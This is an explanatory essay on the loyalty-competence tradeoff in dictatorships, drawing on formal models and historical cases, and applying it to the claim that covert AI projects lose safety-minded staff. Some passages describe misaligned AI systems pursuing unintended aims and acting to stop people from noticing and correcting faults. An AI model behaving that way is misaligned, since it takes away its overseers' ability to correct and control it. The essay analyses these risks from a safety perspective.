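# The loyalty-competence tradeoff in autocracies and covert projects

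## The claim to be judged

The loyalty-competence tradeoff is an idea from political science about how rulers choose subordinates. A ruler who fears betrayal wants loyal subordinates, but the most able candidates may also be the most likely to leave or change sides. Such a ruler often settles for less able people, and the government makes worse decisions as a result. Scholars developed the idea to explain dictatorships, and some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have since applied it to secret AI projects whose purpose most people would oppose. They argue that such a project, to keep its secret, would have to do without many of the researchers who care most about safety, and would therefore be more likely to build an AI system that does not do what its makers intended.

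In August 1981, Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled the Philippines until 1986, had to choose between loyalty and ability when he picked a new chief of staff for the armed forces. His shortlist of three generals included Fidel Ramos, a West Point graduate who ran the national constabulary, and Fabian Ver, a distant relative who had been Marcos's chief bodyguard for years. Marcos chose Ver, although people generally thought Ramos deserved the post more, as the newspaper columnist Pascual (1998) recalled in *How Ver became AFP chief of staff*. Ramos had also become a brigadier general a year before Ver, but a government lawyer argued that seniority ran from the date when the legislature's appointments commission confirmed a general, and the commission had confirmed Ver first.

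Ver kept his hold on the army even while out of office. In August 1983 an assassin shot the opposition leader Benigno Aquino at Manila's airport, where, as Time's *The Philippines* noted, Ver was ultimately responsible for security. A fact-finding board accused Ver of complicity in the murder. He went on leave to stand trial, and Ramos became acting chief. Yet in July 1985 The Christian Science Monitor's *Marcos aide almost as influential as ever* reported that Ver's protégés were still getting most of the top promotions, and that Ramos had only just managed to advance a few officers of his own. Ver's three sons held key posts in the unit that guarded the president. The Monitor's *Role of Ver family in military* (1984) had reported that the unit's officers tended to come from the same northern province as Marcos and Ver.

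The case shows a ruler passing over the general with the better professional claim in favour of one he trusted. It does not prove that Ver was bad at the job. He ran the country's largest intelligence organisation, and if the board was right about the airport, lack of skill was not the problem there.

### What loyalty and competence mean

Pascual also retells a joke about Marcos's habit of testing his generals, and labels it apocryphal. Marcos is staying at a hotel in New York and orders each of the three shortlisted men to jump out of the window. General Prospero Olivas, a lawyer, answers that his oath and training require him to obey only lawful orders, while Ver asks which floor he should jump from.

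Both men in the joke are loyal, Olivas to the law and Ver to Marcos. The tradeoff concerns Ver's kind of loyalty, which is a willingness to stay with the ruler even when betraying, objecting or leaking would benefit the subordinate or seem right. A general who joins a coup for a better post under the next regime lacks this loyalty. So does an engineer who goes to the press out of conscience, though the engineer may be entirely loyal to the law or to the institution that the ruler is supposed to serve. Loyalty need not be a fixed trait. *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov 2016) presents a formal model in which the subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and the choice affects the dictator's chance of survival.

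Competence also has two senses, which people easily confuse. Usually it means skill at the job, such as commanding an army, running economic policy (Zakharov's example) or training an AI model. In some of the theory it means something narrower, the ability to judge how secure the ruler is. The economist Konstantin Sonin, who built the first formal model of the tradeoff with Georgy Egorov, explained this narrower sense in a Moscow Times article, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent*. He argued that competent subordinates tend to notice a leader's weaknesses and switch sides sooner, so a nervous leader prefers people who will not notice. Because the danger comes from this particular skill, a brilliant irrigation engineer with no feel for politics would not pose the same threat. A ruler who still preferred a worse engineer would need some other reason.

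In an AI project the two senses can nearly coincide. The summary of *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, recommends alignment audits, which are inspections meant partly to ensure that nobody has made an AI system secretly loyal to them. The skill that makes a researcher good at this safety work also makes them well placed to find out what the head of the project is up to.

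A tradeoff exists only where a ruler has to give up some loyalty to get more competence, or the reverse. Loyalty and competence sometimes come together. Reform-minded Philippine officers told The Christian Science Monitor in 1985 that they could work with one Ver loyalist because his staff were all tested combat officers. In later modelling that Gehlbach describes in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, dictators generally recruit people who are neither too incompetent nor too competent, so the theory does not imply that rulers want the least able person they can find.

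### Four ways to end up with a loyal staff

An outsider who finds no critics around a ruler might conclude that the ruler picked the staff for loyalty, which is one of four possible explanations.

**Selection** is the choice of loyal people at the point of entry or promotion, as when Marcos promoted Ver.

A **purge** removes people who are already inside, by dismissal, prison, exile or death. Rulers often combine purges with selection. Sonin's example is Hitler, who in the last months of the war replaced professional military leaders with colleagues from the founding days of the Nazi Party. Selection and purges together make up loyalty screening, in which someone at the top, or someone acting for them, decides who stays.

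**Self-selection** needs no such decision, because people avoid or leave an organisation they dislike before anyone screens them. AI researchers are unusually free to do this because few people have their skills. Brookings' *Researchers united* describes staff who regularly quit to start their own companies, sometimes in competition with their old employer.

**Silence** means that staff see the problem but keep their jobs and either say nothing or tell the ruler what the ruler wants to hear. Sonin suspected that Vladimir Putin was getting inadequate information from subordinates and, in some cases, outright lies. Silence differs from powerlessness. A later paper by Egorov and Sonin deals with regimes where better-informed subordinates cannot stop a disastrous decision.

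Purges, self-selection and silence leave different evidence. A purge leaves names and dates that a historian can count, while self-selection leaves very little, since nobody keeps a list of the people who never applied. Silence does not change the staff list, so a study of who works in a ministry will miss it. The damage from silence can also be easier to reverse, because a silent expert might still speak up if asked in the right way, while an expert who resigned is no longer there to ask. Proof that dictators purge able generals is therefore weak evidence, on its own, about whether able researchers would decline to join a secret laboratory.

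### Frontier models, misalignment and safety staff

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A California Assembly committee analysis describes such models as the largest and most powerful AI systems. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the legal archive AGORA lists as *California SB 53 September 2025*, defines a frontier model more precisely, as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later retraining. A state department has to reconsider the definition every year because the most capable models keep changing. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts.

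Engineers train such a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound instead of writing out its behaviour as a list of instructions. An algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. In a further stage, engineers reward outputs they like and penalise outputs they do not. The method works very well, but developers cannot fully predict or control what the finished model will do.

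The process can go wrong through misalignment, in which the AI system ends up pursuing aims its developers didn't intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward a poor stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but didn't make the answers correct more often. Second, the model may draw the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

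AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* centres its case on the distinction between failures that are easy to notice and dangerous ones, in which the system acts to stop people from noticing and correcting the fault. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. If the system is more capable than its overseers and has wide access to their computers, one dangerous failure could be enough for a catastrophe.

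The word "misaligned" sometimes covers any conflict between an AI system and society's values. In the argument about covert projects, it means only that a system does not obey the people who built it. If a small group builds an AI system to help it overthrow a government, and the system does what it was built to do, then it is aligned in this narrower sense, however terrible the result for everyone else. The claim is that such a group also runs a higher risk of a second disaster, in which the system does not obey the group.

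Safety staff are the people an AI company employs to prevent serious harm from its models. Some run systematic tests of what a model can do and how it behaves (evaluations), or attack the model on purpose to find weaknesses (red-teaming). Others study a model's internal workings for signs of trouble, or build ways to monitor the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Safety staff also draft safety frameworks, which set out the tests and precautions a company will apply as its models grow more capable. At least 12 companies had a framework by late 2025, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). California now requires the largest developers to publish one, and to send the state regular summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company.

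Much of this work leads to recommendations that other people would rather not hear. AI Futures Project describes, for example, a redesign that would probably let staff monitor a system's high-level thoughts. The redesign would take a lot of time and money and make the system less powerful, and nobody is sure it would work. It will happen only if someone argues for it despite these drawbacks and someone with authority listens.

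### The argument in five links

*AI-enabled coups* and AI Futures Project have each supplied parts of the argument about covert AI projects. Its full form has five links.

1. **An illegitimate project must avoid objectors.** An objector is a member of staff who would refuse, resign, report or leak on learning what the project is for. A single leak to the right person might end the project.
2. **Avoiding objectors shrinks and skews the pool of talent.** Fewer people are available, and those who remain differ from those who are missing in more than their willingness to keep quiet.
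3. **The people lost are disproportionately safety-minded.** Researchers who give high priority to preventing harm from AI are more likely than their colleagues to object, or to look as if they would.
4. **The small group that remains decides worse.** It has fewer people who might catch a mistake, and fewer who would insist on it once they had.
5. **The project's AI system is therefore more likely to be misaligned.**

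The claim is that a covert project runs a greater risk of losing control of what it builds than a project with the same money and computer chips that can hire openly. The claim can be true even if some covert projects keep control.

Links 3 and 4 are also partly independent of each other. A project might lose its best safety researchers but still have leaders who weigh the remaining advice sensibly, or it might keep several excellent safety researchers but have leaders who ignore them. Either failure could lead to link 5, so rejecting only one of these links does not refute the conclusion.

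### Lawful secrecy and illegitimate aims

In this argument, a project has an illegitimate aim when the people entitled to oversee it would stop it if they knew what it was for. Seizing control of a government is the clearest example. Secrecy alone does not make a project illegitimate, since governments run classified programmes under the law and companies keep products secret until launch.

Some of the problems in the five links arise with any kind of secrecy. AI Futures Project expects that a company that reached AGI would by default keep it secret for some months. During that time, a few dozen people would be responsible for making sure the system was aligned, and a similarly small group of company leaders and government officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. The number of experts would be small because each additional one might leak the secret, so the prediction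 does not depend on anyone having bad intentions.

The head of a secret project with an illegitimate aim has to worry even about honest and careful people, because they might report the aim if they learned it. The leaders of a lawful secret project can tell recruits, at least in outline, what the work is for, and can recruit people who believe in it. A scientist may join a classified weapons programme because the country is at war and the cause seems just. Vetting in such a programme is mainly meant to catch people who might sell secrets or be careless with them, and staff who object can usually take their complaint to officials with the authority to hear it.

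The law sometimes makes the same distinction. California's statute excludes risks from lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, but makes no such exception for unlawful activity.

Real projects can fall between the two types. The Manhattan Project worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly because its leaders feared that Congress would cut off its funding, AI Futures Project notes. It was covert towards a body entitled to oversee it, but its scientists could still believe in its purpose. A project may also start out lawful and change at the top while most of the staff carry on as before. AI Futures Project imagines leaders who reach AGI with decent intentions, then begin to fear that giving up power would put them on trial for reckless decisions they made along the way, and ask their AI systems how to avoid it.

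## When a ruler gains by choosing the less able

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) shows why a selfish, clear-headed dictator might prefer a mediocre adviser, even though a ruler with poor advisers is more likely to make a fatal mistake. In The Moscow Times, Sonin called it a toy model, like the ones high school physics courses use for the atom. Such a model gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise forecasts. The numbers in the examples below are invented, and only their direction matters.

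### A dictator, a vizier and an enemy

The model has three players. The dictator holds power, the enemy wants it, and the vizier (an old title for a sultan's chief minister) judges how dangerous the enemy is. With probability q the enemy is strong and will win unless the dictator pays for an expensive defence. Otherwise the enemy is weak and will lose whatever the dictator does.

A strong enemy always looks strong to the vizier. A weak enemy looks weak with probability θ (theta) and otherwise looks strong too. So θ measures competence in the narrow sense of skill at judging how secure the ruler is. A vizier with θ = 1 never makes a mistake, while one with θ = 0 raises the alarm about everybody. The overall chance that the enemy looks strong is

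x = q + (1 − q)(1 − θ).

The enemy now offers the vizier a bribe, R, payable after victory. An honest vizier who sees a strong enemy reports it. The dictator then pays for the defence and survives, and the vizier collects a wage, w. A treacherous vizier who sees a strong enemy reports that there is nothing to fear. If the enemy really is strong, the dictator falls and the vizier collects R. If the vizier mistook a weak enemy for a strong one, the dictator survives, discovers the lie and pays the vizier nothing.

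When the enemy looks strong, the chance that the enemy really is strong is q/x. The bribe is therefore worth R × q/x to the vizier, who compares that with a certain w and stays loyal if

R ≤ w × x/q = w × [1 + (1 − q)(1 − θ)/q].

Suppose that strong and weak enemies are equally likely (q = 0.5) and that the wage is 1. A vizier who never makes a mistake knows that an enemy who looks strong will win, so he will accept any bribe above 1. A vizier with θ = 0 learns nothing from looking, so he still thinks the odds are even and will only accept a bribe above 2. The two men are equally greedy, and the second is more loyal only because he is less sure that the enemy will win.

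### How much competence the dictator wants

The dictator also has a reason to want an able vizier, because each false alarm leads to an unneeded defence that costs C. To find the best compromise, suppose that the bribe is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and A, the most the enemy could offer. Staying in power is worth Y to the dictator, who sets the vizier's wage and chooses his competence.

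For any size of bribe that the dictator wants the vizier to resist, the part of the expected bill that depends on competence is proportional to q/x + Cx/A. The first term comes from wages, since a vizier who is surer of his judgement (a lower x) costs more to keep loyal. The second comes from defences, since a vizier who raises more alarms (a higher x) causes more of them. The sum is smallest when x = √(Aq/C), and turning x back into competence gives the dictator's preferred vizier:

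θ* = 1 − (√(Aq/C) − q)/(1 − q).

With A = 10, Y = 20 and C = 8, the results are as follows.

| Chance that the enemy is strong (q) | Chance that the enemy looks strong (x) | Preferred competence (θ*) | Chance that the vizier resists the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 43% |

As the danger grows, the dictator chooses a vizier who is worse at recognising a weak enemy and gets more loyalty in return. The dictator also prefers a less competent vizier when the enemy is richer. If A rises from 10 to 15 while q stays at 0.5, preferred competence drops from 0.42 to 0.06. Loyalty does not rise in this case, because the bribes are larger too, and the chance that the vizier resists them falls from 24% to about 13%. A larger loss from false alarms makes the dictator prefer more competence, and raising C from 8 to 10 lifts the preferred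 level from 0.42 to 0.59.

Y does not appear in the formula for θ*, so in this version a dictator with more to lose pays the vizier more but chooses the same level of competence.

The formula is consistent with a positive wage only if Y is greater than A × (2/x − 1). Since x cannot exceed 1, Y must be greater than A, as it is in the example, but the paper's Assumption 1 appears to rule that out. According to the paper, its qualitative results also hold at corner solutions, where the best choice lies at the edge of the allowed range. Even so, an analyst should not rely on the formula for calculations with real figures. The underlying idea is better supported, because *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) rebuilds the game in a more general form and again finds that a better-informed subordinate sells out for less.

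### Why harsher punishment does little

A dictator can't rely on the threat of a terrible punishment to keep a clever vizier loyal, because a dictator who has fallen can't punish anyone. The vizier has to fear punishment only if he betrays a dictator who then survives, and the better his information, the less likely he is to make that mistake.

The 2026 version makes it possible to put numbers on this. There the subordinate can err in both directions. His signal is right with probability θ, which now runs from one half (a coin toss) to 1. A surviving ruler who catches him lying inflicts a punishment worth π (pi). When his signal is that the ruler is vulnerable, he stays loyal if

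R ≤ w + [(1 − q)(1 − θ)/(qθ)] × (w + π).

Take a wage of 1 and even odds again. The table gives the reward above which the subordinate turns traitor.

| How often his signal is right (θ) | Punishment of 1 | Punishment of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.33 | 8.33 |
| 90% | 1.22 | 2.22 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Making the punishment ten times worse has a large effect on a man who is often wrong, a small effect on one who is usually right, and no effect on one who is always right.

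Promised rewards have the same weakness. A pension, a ministry or a share in a venture is worth something only if the person who promised it can still deliver it. Paying in advance avoids this problem, but the subordinate then keeps the money whether or not he stays loyal.

In the 2026 paper, R stands for the subordinate's affinity with the opposition, which the ruler cannot see, so R need not be a bribe. This brings the model closer to the argument about covert AI projects, where objectors would act out of conscience. Egorov and Sonin assume that affinity is independent of competence, and add that their result would be stronger if abler people tended to have more affinity with the opposition. The third link of the argument about covert projects is a similar claim, that the researchers who are best at safety work are also the most likely to side with the people the project is hiding from.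 The model gives no reason to believe this claim, but it shows how much depends on it.

The model leaves out another difference between conscience and greed. The vizier betrays when he thinks the enemy will win, but an engineer who would report a crime whatever the odds doesn't need to judge them. Hiring people who judge odds poorly would therefore not protect the head of the project, who would have to avoid people with that kind of conscience, whatever their ability.

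### Able people have somewhere else to go

Zakharov reached a similar conclusion by a different route. In his model, subordinates are either good or bad at their jobs, and each chooses how loyal to be. They don't need special insight into the ruler's weakness. A subordinate who loses his post when a dictator falls may find another under the next ruler, who also has a use for talent, so an able subordinate loses less when the dictator falls.

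Suppose a post is worth 10 to whoever holds it. If the dictator falls, the able minister has an 80% chance of getting an equally good post and the mediocre one has a 20% chance. On average, the able minister would lose 2 and the mediocre one would lose 8. So the mediocre minister has four times as much reason to protect the dictator, without being any more devoted.

In Zakharov's model, dictators who care about economic results hire more competent people and have shorter careers as a result. Dictators who give more weight to the future hire incompetent people more often, because they value survival more. A long reign in the model is therefore not a sign of good management, which Zakharov says is consistent with what we observe.

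An AI engineer with several job offers is much more like Zakharov's able minister than like the vizier. In some ways the engineer is freer than the minister, who has to wait for a change of ruler before anyone else will hire him. The engineer can move to a competitor within days, whether or not the old project survives. The threat of dismissal, which is much of what keeps a mediocre official obedient, therefore has little effect on such an engineer.

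An engineer who quits quietly deprives a covert project of a skilled worker, but the project is in danger only if the engineer talks. Good job offers make it easier to talk as well as to quit, although the effect on talking is smaller if other employers are wary of people who have exposed a former boss. The head of the project can also outbid competitors, at least for staff who care mainly about money.

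Zakharov's mechanism gives the head of a covert project a reason to worry about any brilliant person with other job offers, whether a chip designer or a safety researcher. This supports the second link of the argument, that avoiding objectors shrinks and skews the pool of talent, but not the third, that the missing people are disproportionately safety-minded. The vizier model slightly supports the third link, because safety auditors are better placed than most engineers to discover what the head is planning.

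Subordinates who were harmless when they arrived can also become dangerous over time. *The Dictator's Inner Circle* uses a model in which a minister's capacity to stage a coup grows while he holds office. The study fits the model to cabinet ministers in postcolonial sub-Saharan Africa, whose risk of losing their posts rises at first and then drops once they have entrenched themselves in the regime. A ruler who removes ministers just as they are learning the job will have an inexperienced cabinet, even if he never chose a less able candidate over a more able one. The same could happen in a covert project, where staff who stay longer have more chances to work out what it is for.

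### How repression makes the advice worse

The models so far describe a single choice of subordinate. In the 2026 paper, Egorov and Sonin try to explain why dictators who begin with brilliant advisers often end up with poor ones and make disastrous decisions, such as the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They call this end state "degenerate autocracy."

In each round of the game, the leader chooses a subordinate and may face a challenger, and the winner of any struggle decides whether to execute the loser. Executing a rival makes a challenge in the next round possible rather than certain, but it also gives the leader a reputation for killing. A leader who has executed one rival will execute the next, because they have no good reputation left to protect. Anyone who defeats such a leader knows this and will execute them for safety, at least if the defeated leader is unlikely to die of natural causes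 soon.

Losing power is now much worse for the leader than before. The wage and the punishment are fixed in this version, so the leader can get more loyalty only by accepting less competence. The leader's preferred level of competence provably falls as the gap between winning and losing grows. A frightened leader with an obedient and poorly informed staff may then turn to repression again, so that repression and low competence reinforce each other.

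The mathematical result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. A leader with high stakes picks a less able subordinate because doing so lowers the chance of losing power. The extra mistakes that follow are precautions taken when there was no danger. To explain a ruinous war, Egorov and Sonin also argue that a subordinate who is bad at judging threats to the ruler will give bad advice on matters where the ruler's survival isn't directly at stake. That is plausible, but it assumes that these abilities go together in real people. The argument about covert AI projects needs a similar assumption, because a person can be hopeless at palace politics and still be very good at spotting a faulty training run.

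The spiral is avoidable. If leaders expect to be spared as long as they haven't executed rivals themselves, sparing rivals can be worth the risk, and losing power is then safe enough that they can appoint competent subordinates. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for example, coups were frequent but the losers often survived. Of 54 leaders, 17 held office more than once, and General Santa Anna returned at least five times. But a pattern of executions can always sustain itself, because leaders who expect their successors to execute them whatever they do gain nothing by holding back. Where leaders use repression, making it more effective leads them to choose even less competent subordinates.

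Some rulers also seem to return to choosing more competent subordinates. Francisco Franco brought in technocrats for the Spanish reforms of 1957–59, when his regime was about two decades old. Egorov and Sonin treat this as consistent with their theory because the reforms followed a sharp fall in repression.

For a covert project, the closest counterpart to an execution is a step its leaders can't take back, such as lying to investigators or illegally retaliating against an employee. That step might raise the penalty for exposure from a cancelled project and some embarrassment to prison. If the model is a fair guide, the leaders will then give loyalty more weight than they did when they hired their first team, so an assessment of that team could soon be out of date.

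### When rulers can afford able people

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, dispute the idea that rulers gain by choosing incompetent people. The dilemma is that an army strong enough to protect a government is also strong enough to overthrow it. In their model, the ruler chooses both a general's competence and his resources, meaning troops and weapons. Military strength is competence multiplied by resources, so a general who is twice as competent needs half the resources to be equally strong. Competence costs the ruler nothing extra, while resources are expensive. If the general looks too powerful, the ruler therefore does better to keep the most competent one available and give him fewer troops and weapons.

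They also object that competence in the vizier model has nothing to do with the ability to defeat the enemy. If a dull vizier made defeat more likely, as a dull general surely would, saving money on his loyalty would look much less attractive. The objection is strong where the ruler's safety depends on how well the job is done.

Their argument also covers outside threats, which do not disappear after a coup. A general who seizes power has to fight the same rebels or the same foreign army, and he gains nothing if they defeat him. Suppose he commands a force of strength 4 and the ruler's personal defences have strength 1. His current privileges are worth 0.25 on a scale where ruling is worth 1, and he loses 0.3 by staging a coup. Against an outside threat of strength 1, loyalty is worth 0.20 to him and a coup 0.34, so he rebels. Against a threat of strength 4, loyalty is worth about 0.13 and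 a coup 0.10, so he stays loyal. He switches from rebellion to loyalty at a threat strength of about 3.3. Coups happen in this model when the general knows the size of the threat but the ruler has overestimated it and so given him more than was safe.

A ruler can keep a general from taking the palace by withholding ammunition, but withholding resources works less well against leaks, because an engineer needs very few to tell a journalist what is going on. The engineer is dangerous because of what they know, and people who are supposed to catch mistakes in an AI system need to know a good deal.

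Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, is less optimistic about strong threats. An army can be disloyal by staging a coup or by standing aside while a popular uprising or a rebellion removes the ruler. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to save the old ruler, even if they would never stage a coup themselves. This is close to Zakharov's point, applied to a whole institution. In Paine's account, the tradeoff eases only when the challengers are radical enough to threaten everyone at the top of the regime, because then the able officers would fall with the ruler.

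Whether a ruler gains from an able deputy also depends on the ruler's own ability. In the theory that Gehlbach is developing with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, the danger is that the deputy may try to take the ruler's place. An incompetent dictator may be better off with no deputy at all, as Idi Amin was in Uganda, where he often served as his own defence minister. The same is true where holding power is very lucrative, since any deputy would be tempted to take it. A highly competent ruler can expect to win a contest for power, so he can risk appointing a talented deputy. Kemal Atatürk relied for most of his fifteen years in power on İsmet İnönü, who later succeeded him as president of Turkey. Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptions, since they require an able ruler and the luck of finding the right deputy at the right time.

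Shared history can also help. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded by rebels are usually very durable because their leaders already had to give commanders real control to win battles. After victory, the former comrades believe one another's promises to share power. Founders who had built a company together over many years might trust each other for similar reasons, and an outsider would be wrong to assume that such a group must lack talent.

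Having more than one adviser can sometimes make able advisers safer too. Egorov and Sonin's 2026 paper includes a variant with two advisers, in which a traitor profits only if the other adviser also betrays the ruler. With the wage and punishment both set at 1 and even odds, a sole adviser who is right 90% of the time would betray the ruler for any payment above 1.22. If he has an equally able colleague who would betray the ruler only half the time, he needs about 3.9. The ruler can therefore appoint abler people to a council than to a single post. A covert project has no such protection against leaks, because one person can expose it and each extra member of staff adds to the risk.

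### What an assessor should look for

The models reach different conclusions about strong threats because they assume different kinds of threat. A threat that would ruin the ruler but reward a defector makes able people dangerous to him, while one that would ruin everyone makes them loyal. Exposure by the authorities is usually of the first kind, since a prosecutor wants the head of the project and may well treat an engineer who came forward favorably. Fear of a hostile foreign power is closer to the second. If a project's staff sincerely believe that a rival country will destroy them all unless they succeed, its head may be able to keep very competent people.

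**Rich rivals** are easier to observe from outside. For a covert AI project, they include competing companies, foreign governments and any public body that pays people to report wrongdoing. In the vizier model, larger rewards for defectors push a determined ruler towards less competent staff. Legislators who offer whistleblowers generous payments could therefore stop some illegitimate projects but leave those that go ahead anyway with less competent staff. The payments may still be worth it, since the projects they stop would have no chance to lose control of their AI.

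An assessor can estimate whether staff have **good outside options** from salaries and from how often people change employers. The figures need to cover the project's actual staff, since a famous researcher and a junior engineer on a work visa may have very different prospects. The assessor also needs to consider whether someone could leave this project without damaging their record.

The remaining condition, that **errors do little harm**, is the hardest for covert AI projects to meet. Rulers sacrifice competence more readily when it brings them little benefit. In Egorov and Sonin's formula, this happens when false alarms do the ruler little harm, and in Zakharov's model, when doing the job well brings little gain. But skill matters enormously in training a frontier model, and the head of the project could lose everything by losing control of the result. A head who understood this would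 have a strong reason to hire the best safety researchers and accept the risk of exposure. The tradeoff is dangerous mainly under someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely or easy to fix, and therefore sees little to lose by doing without those researchers.

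## What promotions and purges show

The models explain why a ruler might do better with loyal subordinates than with able ones. Whether rulers actually choose this way is a separate question from whether their armies and ministries then perform worse, because a ruler may pass over the best candidate for someone almost as good. Performance can also fall for reasons that have little to do with ability, such as when a purge has left posts empty or frightened the people who remain.

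Staff lists don't show loyalty or competence, so researchers infer both from career records. They often treat a past posting alongside the ruler as a sign of loyalty, and a degree or a war record as a sign of competence. Their findings depend heavily on how accurate these signs are.

### Promotions in the Chinese army

For *How the Party Commands the Gun*, Mattingly (2022) collected more than 10,000 career appointments of about 1,200 officers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The main analysis covers 674 officers from 1978 to 2019 who reached at least the level of deputy commander of a military region. Mattingly counts an officer as tied to a top leader if the officer once served in a region where that leader held a post overseeing local military affairs. The paper uses training at a college or military academy and combat experience since 1949 as proxies for competence.

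Such a tie can involve real favours. In 2000, when Xi Jinping was governor of Fujian, the province pledged to halve its government workforce, but Xi promised the region's military leaders that he would spare the defence forces. Wang Jiaocheng, the region's deputy chief of staff, would have met Xi at regular defence meetings. After Xi became China's leader, he gave Wang command of a military region.

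Mattingly looked at which officers became full members of the Central Committee, a party body of around 200 people that helps decide who leads the country.

| Officer's background | Share who became members without it | Share who became members with it |
|---|---|---|
| Tie to a top leader | 21% | 41% |
| College or academy training | 16% | 29% |
| Combat experience | 19% | 50% |

After adjusting for age and other differences between the groups, Mattingly found that a tie added 15 percentage points, training 9 and combat experience 24. China's leaders rewarded connections, but they rewarded combat experience at least as much, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dictators simply prefer mediocre people.

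The balance seemed to shift with the kind of danger the leaders faced. Mattingly identifies two periods of unusual danger at home, around the party congresses of 1987 and 2012. Mass protests and a split in the leadership occurred in the first, and the second followed the politician Bo Xilai's open campaign for power. In these periods 39% of the generals on the Central Committee had a tie to a top leader, compared with 21% at other times. Around the 1997 congress, after a crisis over Taiwan raised tensions with the United States, 23% of the generals on the committee had combat experience, compared with 6% at other times. Both changes fit the models, because a rival at home can reward a general who changes sides, while a lost war would threaten the general as well as the ruler.

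The result for domestic threats is fragile. Jetter and Swasito (2024), in *A Comment on "How the Party Commands the Gun"*, reproduced the main results with the data behind the published version. But when they replaced Mattingly's choice of dangerous periods with definitions drawn from data, the effect of ties changed in size and sometimes in direction. The foreign-threat result kept its direction more reliably, although its size also varied. The rise from 21% to 39% therefore describes two moments in Chinese politics and is weak evidence of a general rule.

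The foreign-threat result comes mainly from one congress. China last fought a full-scale war in 1979, against Vietnam, so part of the rise may have occurred because veterans of that war had reached the age at which they were eligible for the top posts.

A tie to the ruler is also ambiguous evidence of why an officer was promoted. A leader who has worked with an officer knows something about both the officer's loyalty and his competence, so promoting a former colleague can be a way to get both. Mattingly notes that the party has information outsiders never see, such as how officers perform in training exercises. A general who looks like a crony to outsiders may have had the best results in his region.

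### Whom rulers remove

Egypt's new rulers faced a sharp form of the tradeoff in July 1952, when junior officers led by Gamal Abdel Nasser overthrew the king. They wanted to transform the economy but had little administrative experience, and the people who knew how to run the ministries had served the old regime. Ketchley and Wenig (2023), in *Purging to Transform the Post-Colonial State*, tracked 674 ministers and senior bureaucrats who held office just before the coup. The most senior officials and those with connections to the king were the most likely to lose their posts. Experienced bureaucrats and those with university degrees were more likely to keep them.

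These measures are crude, since a degree doesn't prove that an official was competent, but the pattern doesn't fit the simplest version of the tradeoff. The officers removed people who looked dangerous and tried to keep those who looked useful. A ruler with ambitious plans and no expertise has a lot to lose by dismissing experts.

Danger also explains much of the pattern in a wider sample. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, studied 572 members of the inner circles of 16 dictatorships between 1922 and 2020, including the Soviet Politburo and Chile's military junta. Rulers purged 91 of them, or about 16%. They purged 32% of the members who had been there from the start of the regime, compared with 11% of those who joined later.

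Goldring and Matthews argue that founding members are dangerous because they negotiated their posts when the ruler still needed them, have followers of their own, and know one another from seizing power together. Across the 16 regimes in the study, the ruler's oldest associates were three times as likely to fall as the newcomers. This is a reason not to rely too much on Meng and Paine's point that shared history helps comrades trust one another, though it may do so in regimes that grew out of a rebellion. The study doesn't measure competence, so it can't show whether the people who fell were abler than those who stayed. The researchers also picked the regimes for variety, not at random.

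### Stalin's generals

The best test of whether a ruler targeted able people comes from the Soviet Union. In *The Anatomy of the Great Terror*, Zakharov and Sonin (2025) used archives and published biographies to trace 1,844 officers of general rank who were alive when Stalin's purge of the Red Army began in May 1937. Both economists had earlier built models of the loyalty-competence tradeoff, the theory they were testing. They counted an officer as a victim if the authorities executed him, sent him to a prison camp or held him until he died, but not if they arrested and later released him. By this definition, more than half of the generals were victims. The share rose with rank, from 50% of brigade commanders whose fate historians know to 62% of division commanders and 87% of those above them.

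No record of the generals' skill exists, so Zakharov and Sonin relied mainly on age to estimate it. If an army promotes people partly for ability and partly for years of service, a man who reaches a given rank young must have more ability than one who reaches it late. A 40-year-old general had a 65.8% chance of becoming a victim, compared with 38.1% for a 60-year-old with otherwise average characteristics.

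This is a large difference, but Zakharov and Sonin also give another possible explanation. Young men are more likely to take part in rebellions and other risky politics, so Stalin may have feared the younger generals for their boldness. The argument from ability also holds only if promotions before 1937 depended on merit.

More direct signs of ability support the theory less. Generals who had won the Order of the Red Banner, the country's only military decoration until 1930, were at no greater risk than others. Advanced military education by 1923 raised the risk by about 9 percentage points in one version of the analysis, but the estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence. High rank in the Imperial Army raised it by 14 points, but that result also weakened when Zakharov and Sonin added more information about the generals' connections. Stalin may well have singled out his ablest officers,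 but the evidence for this depends heavily on treating youth as a sign of talent.

Ethnicity and career history also strongly affected a general's risk. About 90% of ethnic Latvian generals became victims, compared with 53% of ethnic Russians. An official visit to Germany raised the risk by 13 percentage points, while service in the First Cavalry Army, whose old commanders were close to Stalin, lowered it by 12.

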